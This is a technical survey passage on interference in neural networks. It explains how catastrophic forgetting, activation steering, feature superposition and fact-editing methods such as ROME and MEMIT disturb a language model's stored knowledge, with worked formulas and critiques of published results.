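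McClelland and colleagues tried changing the order of practice instead. They used a network that the psychologist David Rumelhart had designed to learn facts about eight plants and animals, for example that a robin can grow, move and fly. After the network had gone through these facts 500 times, they taught it that penguins are birds that can swim but cannot fly. The network practised this new information alone in one condition and mixed in with all the earlier facts in the other.

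Practising the penguin fact alone was faster but did much more harm. The network began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as able to swim and unable to fly. Its answers about birds got much worse, while those about fish improved slightly, because fish can do everything a penguin can. With mixed practice, the network learned about penguins slowly but showed almost no interference, because training corrected any change that spoiled the robin fact the next time robins came up.

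The researchers proposed that the brain solves the problem similarly, with the hippocampus storing new experiences quickly and the neocortex absorbing them gradually, mixed with other experience. McClelland later linked catastrophic interference to rapidly learning information that is inconsistent with prior knowledge.

Mixed practice needs the old material, which may no longer be available. Pseudorehearsal avoids this problem by recording how the network responds to made-up inputs, then practising those responses alongside the new items. McCallum (2007), in *Catastrophic Forgetting and the Pseudorehearsal Solution in Hopfield Networks*, extended the method to Hopfield networks. Larger networks may also forget less. *One System for Learning and Remembering Episodes and Rules* (2024) reports that systems with excess capacity can learn new episodes and rules while remembering old ones. The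 collapse of a network with 50 hidden units is therefore a poor guide to what fine-tuning does to a large language model.

### Changing the memory and changing the cue

All of these learning experiments changed W or its equivalent. We can call this writing interference. In the matrix memory, storing one more pair changes what an old key kᵢ retrieves to

W′kᵢ = Wkᵢ + v_new(k_new·kᵢ)

The disturbance depends on how similar the old key is to the new one, and there is none if the two are at right angles. One modern method for editing facts in a language model's weights uses the same memory model.

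Steering leaves W alone and changes the cue, which we can call reading interference. With the steering vector written as d, since v now stands for a stored value, a linear memory returns

W(k + αd) = Wk + αWd

The extra term αWd does not contain k. The memory adds the same offset to its output for every question, whether the question is about France or photosynthesis. Writing out W shows what the offset is made of:

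αWd = α[v₁(k₁·d) + v₂(k₂·d) + v₃(k₃·d) + …]

The offset is a blend of all the stored values, each weighted by how much its key overlaps with the steering vector d. If d is at right angles to every key, the offset is zero and steering does nothing in this memory. Otherwise, the offset raises the scores of some answers and lowers others, and each answer's score changes by the same amount whatever the question.

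A constant offset flips an answer only when it exceeds that answer's lead, as with Paris and Lyon earlier, so the loss of accuracy is not constant. In the first version of the capitals memory, Paris leads Rome by 0.4 on the France question. Steering with d = (0, 1) adds 0.8α to Rome and nothing to Paris, so the answer flips once α passes 0.5. The same steering increases Rome's lead on the Italy question, where Rome is the correct answer.

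In this example, the corrected W withstands steering no better, even though it has no crosstalk. The table shows how the same push affects the France question in three memories.

| Memory | Paris's lead before steering | Lead lost per unit of strength | Strength at which the answer flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys overlap by 0.6, simple sum | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Keys overlap by 0.6, corrected W | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
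| Keys at right angles | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The corrected memory starts with a larger lead, but to tell similar keys apart it has to amplify the small differences between them, and this amplifies the push too. Overlap can therefore be harmless in normal use and still make a memory easier to disrupt. If something similar happens in a language model, good accuracy before steering is a poor guide to how large a push the model can withstand.

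Anderson worked out a related case in 1972 while analysing how close a cue must be to a stored pattern for the memory to recognise it. Adding a disturbance Δf to a cue f changes the memory's output from Af to Af + AΔf, where A is the memory matrix. Anderson kept the cue's length fixed, as rotation steering does, and considered a memory with a single stored pattern. The recognition signal is then proportional to the square of the cosine of the angle between the disturbed cue and the original. Turning the cue by 45 degrees halves the signal, although the stored pattern has not changed.

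Other kinds of steering disturb the output less uniformly than plain addition. Removing a direction s subtracts (k·s)Ws from the output, so the disturbance always lies along the same line but is larger for questions whose cues extend further along s. When a feature is clamped, the size of the disturbance depends on how active the feature already was. Engineers can also build the removal of a direction into the weights, which changes the matrix but affects each answer exactly as removing the direction from the cue would. The important distinction is between replacing particular stored associations and altering how all of them are read.

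Steering is therefore much closer to a corrupted cue than to catastrophic forgetting. Hetherington and Seidenberg had to retrain their network to recover the ones, whereas removing the vector is enough to restore a model steered while it runs. The Qwen model went through both kinds of change. Fine-tuning stored new facts in its weights, and run-time steering then stopped it from stating most of them. The model may have scored those facts only slightly above rival answers, which would make its answers easy to change, but the researchers did not measure the margins.

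The constant offset also suggests that wrong answers should cluster on the few options it favours. Phi-3 Mini's preference for option C is consistent with this but does not prove it. Changed weights can produce a similar pattern, as in the penguin experiment, where new learning led the network to give the same wrong answer about many animals. Checking whether accuracy returns when the vector is removed gives better evidence of reading interference than the pattern of errors does.

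A real language model is not a single linear memory, so its offset will vary from one question to another. The nonlinear function inside a feed-forward layer can cause this variation. Suppose the function passes positive matches and turns negative ones into zero. A stored key that matches the current activation at −0.5 then adds nothing to the output. Steering that raises the match by 0.4 still adds nothing, but steering that raises it by 1 brings in an unrelated value at half strength. For another question with a different starting match, the same value might enter with much less steering or not at all. Attention adds further variation, because steering can change which earlier tokens the model reads from. Rescaling the activation does not cause variation by itself, because dividing every score by the same number leaves their order unchanged. Because of this variation across questions, the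 constant offset is best used as a baseline, and damage that differs from it needs an explanation involving the layers' nonlinear response.

### Interference within a prompt

Language models can also show interference when nobody has changed their weights or activations. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, adapted the two-list experiment to a single prompt and tested 39 models. The prompt assigned a value to each of 46 categories, such as impressionism for visual art, and then repeatedly replaced it with others, such as baroque. Each category received 3 to 300 values in total. The model then had to name either a category's first value, which tests retroactive interference, or its latest, which tests proactive interference.

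With 3 values per category, average accuracy was about 94% on both questions. With 300, it fell to about 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. Retroactive interference hurt every model less than proactive interference did, the reverse of what researchers usually find in people on comparable tasks. When asked for the first value, models gave no value in 51% of their errors, whereas when asked for the latest, they gave another value from the right category in 56%. They almost never gave a value that was absent from the prompt.

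Chattaraj and Raj interpret the loss of first values as overwriting, in which later items corrupt earlier ones. This cannot be literally true of a model in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, because later items cannot change the activations already computed for the first value. The text also remains in the prompt. Both kinds of failure are therefore failures to retrieve information, and they show that a language model can lose access to most of the information it needs while all of it is still present. The experiment resembles steering in that respect.

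The resemblance does not establish a shared mechanism. In the prompt task, hundreds of competing items match the same cue, and attention has to select one by its position. In steering, an engineer adds one vector to the activations, and the prompt may contain no competing items. Chattaraj and Raj did not steer the models or examine their attention, and they describe their explanations, including one based on superposition, as post hoc. The prompts also grew from 138 entries to 13,800 as the number of updates rose, so the experiment does not fully separate interference from the difficulty of reading a long text.

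The evidence for the superposition explanation is that larger models resisted retroactive interference better, with size accounting for about half of the variation between models. This would be expected if larger models can keep their representations further apart. But the sizes of the proprietary models are estimates, and some look implausible, since the study lists GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano at the same 2.5 trillion parameters. Interference also cannot explain why one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, recalled none of the first values when each category had 3 values but 76% when each had 300. Even if the effect of size is reliable, it could arise because larger models represent the items with less overlap or because they are better at following the instruction to pick the first one.

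## Superposition: more features than dimensions

In a matrix memory, stored pairs disturb one another when their keys overlap. Features inside a language model may also have to overlap because there are so many. An activation in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 numbers, so at most 4,096 directions can be at right angles to one another. If the model represents more features than that, some of their directions overlap, and pushing the activation along one changes what later layers read along another. The size of the change depends on the size of the overlap. Researchers have studied this overlap mostly in networks small enough to inspect completely.

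### How sparse features share dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks on artificial data. Each input was a list of feature values, x, in which most values were zero and the rest were random numbers between 0 and 1. The network had to compress this list into a shorter one, h, and then rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, so h is a sum of directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and b contains a learned constant for each feature. The matrix WᵀW contains the dot product of every pair of directions. Its off-diagonal entries are the overlaps, which determine how much an active feature leaks into the readouts of the others.

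When a network with two dimensions was given five features that were rarely zero, it represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, it represented more than two. When all five were equally important and each was active 5% of the time, their directions formed a regular pentagon. A network without the ReLU never represented more features than it had dimensions, however sparse the data.

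The pentagon shows what the ReLU does. Neighbouring directions overlap by 0.31 and the others by −0.81. If one feature has the value 1, the five readouts are 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. The ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and a bias of −0.31 brings the two small positive ones to zero. The bias also lowers the correct readout to 0.69, but the directions in the trained networks were slightly longer, which compensated for this.

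This only works if features rarely occur together. The survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, gives the simplest case, in which two features share one dimension:

h = x₁ − x₂

A model can store two features, each either 0 or 1, in a single number h by subtracting the second from the first. h is positive when only the first is present and negative when only the second is, so a ReLU readout fails only when both are present and cancel out. If each feature appears independently in 1% of inputs, both appear together in one input in 10,000. The best linear readout explains only half of the variation in either feature, however rare they are. A researcher who looks for a feature with a linear classifier may therefore miss one that a nonlinear layer can recover almost perfectly.

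Steering removes the protection that sparsity provides. If an engineer adds the second feature's direction to every token at full strength, the first feature vanishes from every input that contains it, up from 1% of them before.

In the pentagon, steering can even activate a feature that was neither in the input nor the one being steered. If the five unit-length directions are numbered in order around the pentagon and the input contains feature 1, adding an equal amount of feature 3 produces an activation that points exactly along feature 2, with length 0.62. Features 1 and 3 then have readouts of only 0.19 each, so the bias removes both and only feature 2 remains. This example shows the mechanism but greatly exaggerates its size, because a real model has thousands of dimensions and most of its overlaps should be far smaller.

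### How much overlap is unavoidable

For n directions of length one in m dimensions, with n greater than m, the squared overlaps have a minimum average, which follows from a bound that Shi and colleagues review. Its square root gives a minimum for the typical overlap:

typical overlap ≥ √((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

With 4,096 dimensions and 8,192 features, the minimum is 0.011. With a million features it is 0.0156. Adding more features barely raises it further, because it is already close to its limit of 1/√m, which is 1/64 for m = 4,096 dimensions.

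Random directions also have a typical overlap of 1/√m. So when features greatly outnumber dimensions, training cannot make the average overlap much smaller than it would be by chance. Training can still determine which pairs of features overlap strongly and which hardly overlap at all.

Even when features overlap little on average, interference from several active features can add up and make some features unreadable. Shi and colleagues compare two ways of reading features. If one fixed linear map must read every combination of active features, doubling the number that can be active at once requires roughly four times as many dimensions. A method that searches for the fewest features that explain the activation needs only about twice as many. The later layers of a language model don't exactly match either method, because they alternate matrix multiplications with nonlinear functions. The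 result for linear maps also assumes that feature values stay within a fixed range, but steering can push a feature far beyond its usual values.

A later layer can also read a feature along a different direction from the one that represents it. In the pentagon, reading each feature along its own direction gives a total squared error of 7.5, in units of one feature's variance, while the best linear readout gives 3. These figures assume uncorrelated features that are not sparse, but they show why the overlap between the steering vector and the readout is what matters for steering.

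### What a push does to an unrelated readout

Suppose a later layer reads some feature by taking the dot product of the activation h with a direction f. If an engineer adds a push of size α along the steering direction d, the readout becomes

f·(h + αd) = f·h + α(f·d)

The shift is α(f·d). Like the offset in a linear memory, it does not depend on the prompt. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) defines the collateral change on a feature in the same way. A later section covers tests on real models.

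In an illustrative example, the activation has 4,096 dimensions, the push is half as long as the activation, and an unrelated feature's readout is a tenth of the activation's length. Both f and d have length one.

| Overlap f·d | Where it might occur | Shift, relative to the feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1/64 | a typical pair of random directions | 8% |
| 0.08 | the largest overlap among a million random directions | 40% |
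| 0.2 | practically never among random directions | 100% |

The shift is too small to matter much at the typical overlap, but at an overlap of 0.2 it can double the feature's readout or cancel it. An overlap that large is about 13 times the typical one, so chance would not produce it. Either training placed the two features close together, or the steering vector contains some of the second feature.

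Damage from superposition should therefore come mainly from the minority of features that overlap strongly with the steering vector, unless many small shifts add up. Suppose a later computation sums the readouts of 100 features, and the text activates only one of them, with a strength equal to 10% of the activation's length. If steering shifts each readout by a typical amount and the signs are random, the shifts add up to about 8% of that length, which is nearly as large as the real signal. The total rises to about 80% if all the shifts have the same sign.

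Thresholds can prevent this. If each readout has to exceed a minimum before it enters the sum, small shifts in inactive features add nothing. The next table gives the share of inactive features that a push would wrongly switch on, assuming a minimum of 2% of the activation's length and overlaps that follow a bell curve around zero.

| Size of push, relative to the activation | Overlap needed | Inactive features switched on |
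|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.08 | fewer than one in a million |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 0.02 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 26% |

Doubling the steering strength from 0.5 to 1 activates about 20 times as many features. Thresholds could therefore keep the damage small at low strength and let it grow quickly at higher strength, which fits the accuracy curves of steered models, which are flat at first and then steep. This fit is only weak evidence for thresholds, because the curves would have the same shape without them if accuracy fell only once steering erased the right answer's lead over the alternatives.

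Thresholds also protect only inactive features. A feature that is already active is above its threshold, so its readout moves by the full shift. The model's rescaling of activations also shrinks every other readout, by about 11% when the push is half as long as the activation and at right angles to it. This is more than the typical shift from overlap. A push in any direction has this effect, and it would occur even in a model without superposition.

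Elhage and colleagues tested how vulnerable overlaps made their toy networks to small input changes. They used the most harmful change possible within a tenth of the average input's length. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable, and their vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) studies such attacks in classifiers whose overlaps researchers can measure directly. An attacker looks for the most harmful direction, but an engineer chooses a steering vector for its effect on the target. The attacks therefore show how much damage overlap allows, which may be far more than an ordinary steering vector causes.

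### Which features overlap most

The standard toy data treat features as independent, but real features often occur together. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a similar network to reconstruct which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages of Wikipedia. The network learned to give related words overlapping directions. This overlap was useful because "December" in a passage was evidence for "Christmas", so it helped the network reconstruct that word too.

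Words formed clusters by meaning when the network had 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is common in language model training. Elhage and colleagues had seen a related pattern in artificial data. Their networks placed correlated features at right angles if there was room and close together otherwise.

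If language models do the same, the features that overlap most with a steering vector should often be related to it in meaning. Steering towards refusal would disturb features for danger or caution much more than features for chemistry. That would explain why steering one behaviour affects similar ones, but not why exam accuracy falls broadly.

Broad damage could still come from features that rarely appear in the same text. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks tended to let such features interfere, often by giving them opposite directions. If a feature for refusing a request and one for the boiling point of ethanol almost never occur together, training puts little pressure on the model to separate them. Steering toward refusal during a chemistry question would then activate both features at once, and they would interfere. This is an inference from toy networks, and nobody has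 shown that it accounts for the damage in steered language models.

Overlap that is useful in ordinary text can also become harmful under steering. In ordinary text, a high readout for "December" is evidence for Christmas. If an engineer adds the December direction while the model processes a text about something else, the Christmas readout rises without any evidence for Christmas in the text. Prieto and colleagues note that overlap helps less when the correlations in new data differ from those in the training data. Steering changes those correlations because it activates a feature without the others that usually accompany it.

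Superposition also affects the weights between layers. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) describe how it accidentally connects features in ways that don't help the model. They trained two copies of a network with 100 features and 20 dimensions from different random starting points. The useful connections were clearly positive in both copies, while the accidental connections in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. In a more realistic version, useful and accidental connections overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones would not separate the two kinds.

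An accidental connection may have little effect in ordinary use but a much larger one when steering makes a feature unusually strong. If so, side effects from accidental connections should differ between two models trained identically except for the random seed, while those from related meanings should appear in both. Olah and colleagues ask readers to treat their results as preliminary, and they did not test steering.

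### When the steering vector is a mixture

The calculations so far assume that the engineer adds exactly the target's direction. In practice, the engineer estimates that direction from prompts, and the estimate may also include length, tone or topic. Better prompts can reduce this contamination, but even a perfect estimate would overlap with other features, because the model itself stores them in overlapping directions.

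Let s be the target's true direction and c the direction of whatever else the vector contains, at right angles to s and also of length one. If the steering vector has a cosine of a with the true direction, it is

d = as + √(1 − a²)c

and it shifts an unrelated readout by

α[a(f·s) + √(1 − a²)(f·c)]

The first term comes from overlap and the second from contamination. If a is 0.8 and the rest of the vector is a direction for formal tone, steering shifts the tone readout by about 0.6α, 38 times the shift from a typical random overlap. A vector that looks fairly accurate can therefore do more harm through contamination than through the overlap that superposition makes unavoidable.

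Some contamination is random, and averaging over more prompts reduces it. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) compared the length of the difference vector from each pair of prompts with the length of their average, for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B. A single difference was about twice as long as the average for the behaviours easiest to steer, and more than four times as long for the hardest, because differences that pointed in conflicting directions mostly cancelled out.

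These ratios indicate how many pairs an engineer needs. If the differences scatter randomly around their average and r is the ratio, a vector from n pairs has a cosine of about

1/√(1 + (r² − 1)/n)

with the vector that unlimited pairs would give. With 10 pairs this is 0.88 when r is 2 but only 0.63 when r is 4. With 100 pairs it is 0.99 and 0.93. Braun's measurements agree with this estimate: for most behaviours, vectors from 100 pairs had a cosine above 0.9 with the vector from all 500. The true agreement may be slightly lower, since the 100 pairs were part of the 500.

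More prompts don't help if the contamination is systematic, as when every positive example is longer than its negative counterpart. Braun compared seven prompt formats and found that stable vectors can still differ widely. Some formats included instructions or worked examples, and some ended with the answer already filled in. With instructions and no answer filled in, 10 pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.95 with the full vector for most behaviours. Yet vectors for the same behaviour from different formats had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86.

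Two vectors with a cosine of 0.07 are 86 degrees apart, so if the behaviour has a single true direction, at least one of them is 43 degrees or more from it, which is a cosine of at most 0.73. Some of the disagreement comes from the model doing a different computation when it is about to choose an answer than when it has just given it, rather than from contamination. All seven formats still worked about equally well on average, so an engineer cannot detect contamination by checking that the target behaviour changed. Braun did not measure the formats' effects on unrelated tasks.

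Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested the estimation problem on artificial activations, where they knew the true direction. Each activation combined the target feature with 20 to 120 active background features, and the target was stronger on average in the positive examples. The total number of features ranged from 1 to 100 times the number of dimensions. They capped the overlap between any two features at values from 0.04 to 0.24. In each of 6,000 runs, they estimated a steering vector from 400 pairs and compared it with the true direction.

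They also calculated a signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total scatter within the positive and negative examples. This ratio had the following correlations with properties of the artificial data:

| Property | Correlation with the signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|
| Match between the estimated and true directions | 0.91 |
| Number of active background features | −0.33 |
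| Cap on overlap between features | −0.01 |

Across six real language models and 38 datasets, the same ratio correlated at 0.69 to 0.82 with how strongly steering changed the target behaviour. Bhattarai and Alhanai conclude that the ratio predicts successful steering because it reflects how well the vector matches the true direction, and that the overall geometry of superposition matters much less.

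The experiment measured the effect on the target but not the side effects, so it does not show that overlap is harmless. A vector could match the true direction perfectly and still disturb every feature that overlaps with it. The cap also limits only the most extreme pair of features, so we can infer little from it about overlap in general.

The contamination in the experiment was also random, with background features equally likely to appear in positive and negative examples, so averaging tended to remove them. The researchers did not test a consistent difference between the two sets in length, tone or topic. Such a difference could even raise the signal-to-noise ratio, because it would lengthen the steering vector without adding scatter. A high ratio is therefore a good sign that the prompts differ consistently, but not that they differ in the way the engineer wanted.

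### Objections to the geometric account

A single direction may be the wrong unit for describing some features. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent some quantities along curves and some concepts in several dimensions. Prieto and colleagues found that their network arranged the months in a circle. Adding the same vector to every point on the circle moves some points outwards and others inwards or along the circle, so the effect depends on the month. Braun suspects a similar problem with steering in general, because about a third of test answers moved away from the target behaviour. The readout formula still holds for any linear readout of such an activation, but one number no longer describes how the feature changed.

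Researchers also lack a reliable list of a model's features. Neurons are a poor guide, because two features can activate the same neuron without overlapping. If two features lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, each neuron responds to both features, although neither feature interferes with the other.

Sparse autoencoders estimate the feature directions, but they can split one feature into several. Shi and colleagues also report that autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests, so a good score does not show that an autoencoder has found the directions the model uses. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) counts how many later autoencoder features change when an engineer adds one direction, and any such count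 depends on the autoencoder's quality.

Toy results may not carry over to language models. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what to generalise from their networks, and they suspect that the neat geometric shapes are partly peculiar to those networks. Prieto and colleagues' work supports this caution, since replacing independent features with words from real text was enough to change the geometry. The toy tasks are also far simpler than answering a question. Most of the networks only had to reproduce their input, though Elhage and colleagues trained some to compute the absolute value of each feature. The next section covers measurements of superposition between facts stored in language models, which avoid some of these problems.

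### From overlapping features to wrong answers

Theory can show that some disturbance is unavoidable. If a model's features together span the whole activation space, no steering vector is at right angles to all of them. When n features of length one are spread as evenly as possible over m dimensions, the squared shifts from a push of size α add up to

α² · n/m

whatever the direction of the push. A different steering vector then changes which features it disturbs, but not the total. If exam accuracy depended only on this total, pushes of equal size would do equal damage in every direction, much as Anthropic's 29 features shared one safe range. Real features are unlikely to be spread so evenly, so the total probably varies somewhat between directions.

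The total does not predict how many questions a steered model will get wrong. A large shift in a feature for French punctuation may not affect a chemistry question, while a small shift in another feature could change the answer if the correct option was barely ahead. Toy networks cannot show how many answers will change, because they contain no facts and are scored on how accurately they produce a list of numbers. Steering could make that list much less accurate without changing which feature has the highest value.

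To predict a particular wrong answer, researchers would need to know which readouts the model uses for that question, how much each overlaps with the steering vector, and how much higher the correct answer scores than the alternatives. All three depend on what the model has learned, so researchers have to measure them in the model itself.

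## What happens to other facts when one fact is edited

Model editing lets researchers change one fact in a language model, for example so that it says the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and check what happens to the others. Ideally the others stay the same, but a long series of edits also damages unrelated knowledge, and with some methods the model eventually stops producing readable answers.

Although editing causes writing interference and steering causes reading interference, evidence from editing is still relevant to steering because the best-known editing methods treat part of a layer as a matrix memory. Researchers can therefore calculate how much changing one fact affects another.

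### How ROME and MEMIT rewrite a fact

Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) in 2022. They first measured how much each part of a model contributes to recalling a fact, and found that a few early and middle feed-forward layers contributed most. ROME changes W, the second matrix of one such layer, which they treat as a key-value memory of the kind Kohonen and Anderson described. The key is the layer's internal activation at the subject's last token, such as "Tower", and the value is what W then adds to the residual stream.

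Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, describe the procedure. ROME averages the subject's key over several contexts to get k_e. It then searches for a value v_e that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing what the model otherwise predicts about the subject. Finally, it updates the matrix:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k_e)ᵀ

Λ = (v_e − Wk_e) / (k_eᵀC⁻¹k_e)

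The numerator of Λ is the difference between the value the engineer wants and the value the key currently retrieves. The denominator scales the update so that W′k_e equals v_e.

The matrix C distinguishes this update from the simple rule for storing a pair. C is the sum of kkᵀ over the keys of ordinary text, which researchers estimate from a sample such as Wikipedia. It is large in directions that many keys use, so its inverse shrinks the update there and shifts the edit towards directions that other facts seldom use.

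In the earlier memory with two capitals, the France key was (1, 0) and the Italy key was (0.6, 0.8). ROME would build its update from C⁻¹k_e = (1, −0.75), which is at right angles to the Italy key. Editing France would then leave Italy unchanged, although the two keys overlap by 0.6. The weights would change more than in an update built from the France key itself, because (1, −0.75) has length 1.25 and the France key has length 1.

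MEMIT, from the same group, stores many facts at once. With the new keys in K₁ and their target values in V₁, the update for a layer is

Δ = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

MEMIT spreads the work over several layers. It also balances new facts against old ones, so it no longer stores each new value exactly.

### How many edits a model survives

Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, applied four editing methods to three models and tested them on eight unrelated tasks, including arithmetic, summarisation and question answering. Scores mostly fell as edits accumulated. KN, which changes individual neurons associated with a fact, was the most extreme case. A single KN edit cut the original LLaMA 7B model's scores to nearly zero on every task, although it altered less than 1% of the weights.

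*Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives MMLU scores after different numbers of edits, made one at a time. PMET in the table is a refinement of MEMIT.

| Method | Edits | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 45.9% | 62.3% |
| ROME | 20 | 44.2% | 61.5% |
| ROME | 50 | 27.0% | 38.6% |
| ROME | 100 | 0.1% | 0% |
| MEMIT | 50 | 45.7% | 62.1% |
| MEMIT | 100 | 44.3% | 24.6% |
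| MEMIT | 500 | 0% | 0% |
| PMET | 10 | 45.9% | 62.0% |
| PMET | 20 | 45.9% | 0% |
| PMET | 1,000 | 45.7% | 0% |

PMET looks safe on Llama 2 but disastrous on Mistral. MEND, which uses a separately trained network to compute the weight change, also left Llama 2's score intact after 1,000 edits. Li and colleagues focused on general abilities and did not report how many of the new facts each method stored, so a score may have stayed intact because the edits changed almost nothing.

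A score of zero means the model no longer produced a usable answer. Li and colleagues found that heavily edited models returned empty strings or random characters. After 50 ROME edits, Llama 2 still answered an arithmetic question about software downloads in readable sentences, but it gave 9 instead of the correct answer, 366. After 100 edits, its output was unreadable.

Such a collapse is weak evidence that the model's facts are gone, because ROME rewrites one matrix in one layer and leaves every other weight unchanged. More likely, the damaged layer produces activations that later layers cannot process properly. If so, heavily edited models may fail for a similar reason to strongly steered ones, even though editing is permanent and steering is temporary.

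Li and colleagues' data only weakly support their conclusion that larger models suffer less. They tested six models from the Pythia family, whose MMLU scores before editing were 24% to 28%, about the level of guessing. After ten ROME edits, the two smallest models scored zero and the two in the middle still scored 23% to 25%, but the two largest, with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, scored below 3%. The MEMIT results for two of the models are also identical to the last digit, which suggests a copying error.

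### How much of an edit reaches other facts

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, used ROME's formula to work out what an edit does to every other fact. Take a fact j with the key k_j. Multiplying the edited matrix by this key gives

W′k_j = Wk_j + p(k_e, k_j)·(v_e − Wk_e)

p(k_e, k_j) = (k_eᵀC⁻¹k_j) / (k_eᵀC⁻¹k_e)

The term in brackets is the change the engineer wanted for the edited fact, and p is the share of that change that also applies to fact j. For the edited fact, p is 1. If p is 0, fact j does not change, and if p is negative, its value moves in the opposite direction.

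With δᵢ for the change that the i-th edit makes to its own fact, the total disturbance to fact j after n edits is

p(k₁, k_j)δ₁ + p(k₂, k_j)δ₂ + … + p(kₙ, k_j)δₙ

The same sum applies to facts the engineer has already edited, except that it includes only later edits. The earliest edits therefore receive the most interference.

In the two-capitals memory, p is zero because C⁻¹ cancels the overlap between the keys. It can cancel the overlap completely only when the keys are independent, and three keys cannot be independent in two dimensions. Adding the third question from the earlier example, with the key (0.6, −0.8), therefore raises p between France and Italy to 0.6, so editing France would pass 60% of the change on to Italy.

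Hu and colleagues interpret p geometrically. Whitening stretches and rotates activations until they vary equally in every direction. The numerator of p is the dot product of the two keys after whitening, and the denominator is the squared length of the whitened edited key. An edit therefore leaves another fact untouched only if the two whitened keys are at right angles.

### What the overlaps look like in real models

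To measure p, Hu and colleagues chose 128 facts from CounterFact, a test set that pairs true statements with false replacements. They chose facts that all 11 models in the study could complete correctly. The models belonged to the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families and had up to 13 billion parameters. The researchers computed p for all 128 by 128 pairs of facts at every layer.

Different facts overlapped to some extent in every layer of every model. Most overlaps were close to zero, but a few were very large. In the last layer of Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, the angles between whitened keys clustered around 90 degrees, while the angles between raw activations did not.

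Hu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models would store facts at right angles if they had enough space. But the peak partly follows from whitening itself. If C is computed from the same n keys that it whitens, and the whitened keys have equal lengths, then their typical overlap is exactly the minimum that the previous section gave for n directions in m dimensions. Whitening would therefore bring most overlaps close to zero for almost any large set of activations, however a model stores its facts. C was computed from text other than the 128 facts, so this applies to them only approximately.

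The heavy tails are more informative, although the most striking examples may reflect similar spelling. At the first layer, the overlap between Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky, both native Russian speakers, was 0.87 to 0.98 in the three GPT-2 models, depending on the model and on which name came first, and 1.00 in GPT-J. Hu and colleagues attribute this overlap to closely related knowledge and infer that editing this layer to make French Mayakovsky's native language would also make it Bukovsky's.

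However, each key comes from the subject's last token, and the two Vladimirs' surnames end in the same letters. Pierre Trabaud and Patrick Rambaud, another pair with an overlap of 1.00 in GPT-J, also share an ending, as do "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1". In GPT-J, every pair with an overlap of 1.00 shares an ending, and the next-highest overlap is only 0.13. GPT-J's first feed-forward layer reads the last token before attention has added information from earlier tokens, so two subjects ending in the same token have identical keys there. Editing methods usually work on later layers, where the model has combined the parts of a name. The two Vladimirs illustrate what a high p would do, but they don't show how often real edits involve one.

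Overlaps were more concentrated around zero in larger models. Hu and colleagues measured this with kurtosis, which rises when rare extreme values account for more of the spread, and found that it tended to increase with size within each model family. Kurtosis describes a distribution's shape, not its width, so it only indirectly measures how much facts interfere. Larger models also have longer keys, with 3,072 numbers in GPT-2 Small and 16,384 in GPT-J, which reduces the typical overlap between random directions from 0.018 to 0.008. Facts probably do interfere less in larger models, but the longer keys alone may explain this.

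Each key represents a whole subject rather than a single feature. Suppose a model had separate features for "Russian", "poet" and "dissident", all at right angles. The keys of a Russian poet and a Russian dissident would still overlap, because both contain the "Russian" feature. Overlapping keys are enough to spread an edit, but they don't prove that the underlying features are in superposition.

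### Is superposition the fundamental reason?

Hu and colleagues call superposition "the fundamental reason" why repeated editing fails. They also say interference accumulates linearly and tends towards infinity. Linear growth is doubtful, because the overlaps they measured are centred on zero and should partly cancel.

Suppose all edits are the same size and each overlaps with an unrelated fact by 0.01, about the typical value for random directions in Llama 2 7B. The table shows the total disturbance to that fact as a multiple of one full edit.

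| Number of edits | If signs are independent | If all edits push the same way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 100 |

If the edits' effects on another fact have independent signs, the total disturbance grows with the square root of the number of edits. It grows linearly only if the effects are consistently in the same direction, for instance because the new values share a common component.

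As evidence, Hu and colleagues ran ROME repeatedly on GPT-J and recorded its confidence in facts they had not edited. Confidence fell until the model forgot them. The experiment confirms that repeated editing does harm, but not that the harm grows linearly or that facts with greater overlap lose more confidence. A simple, direct test would be to edit one fact, rank the others by p, and check whether the highest-ranked facts lose the most confidence.

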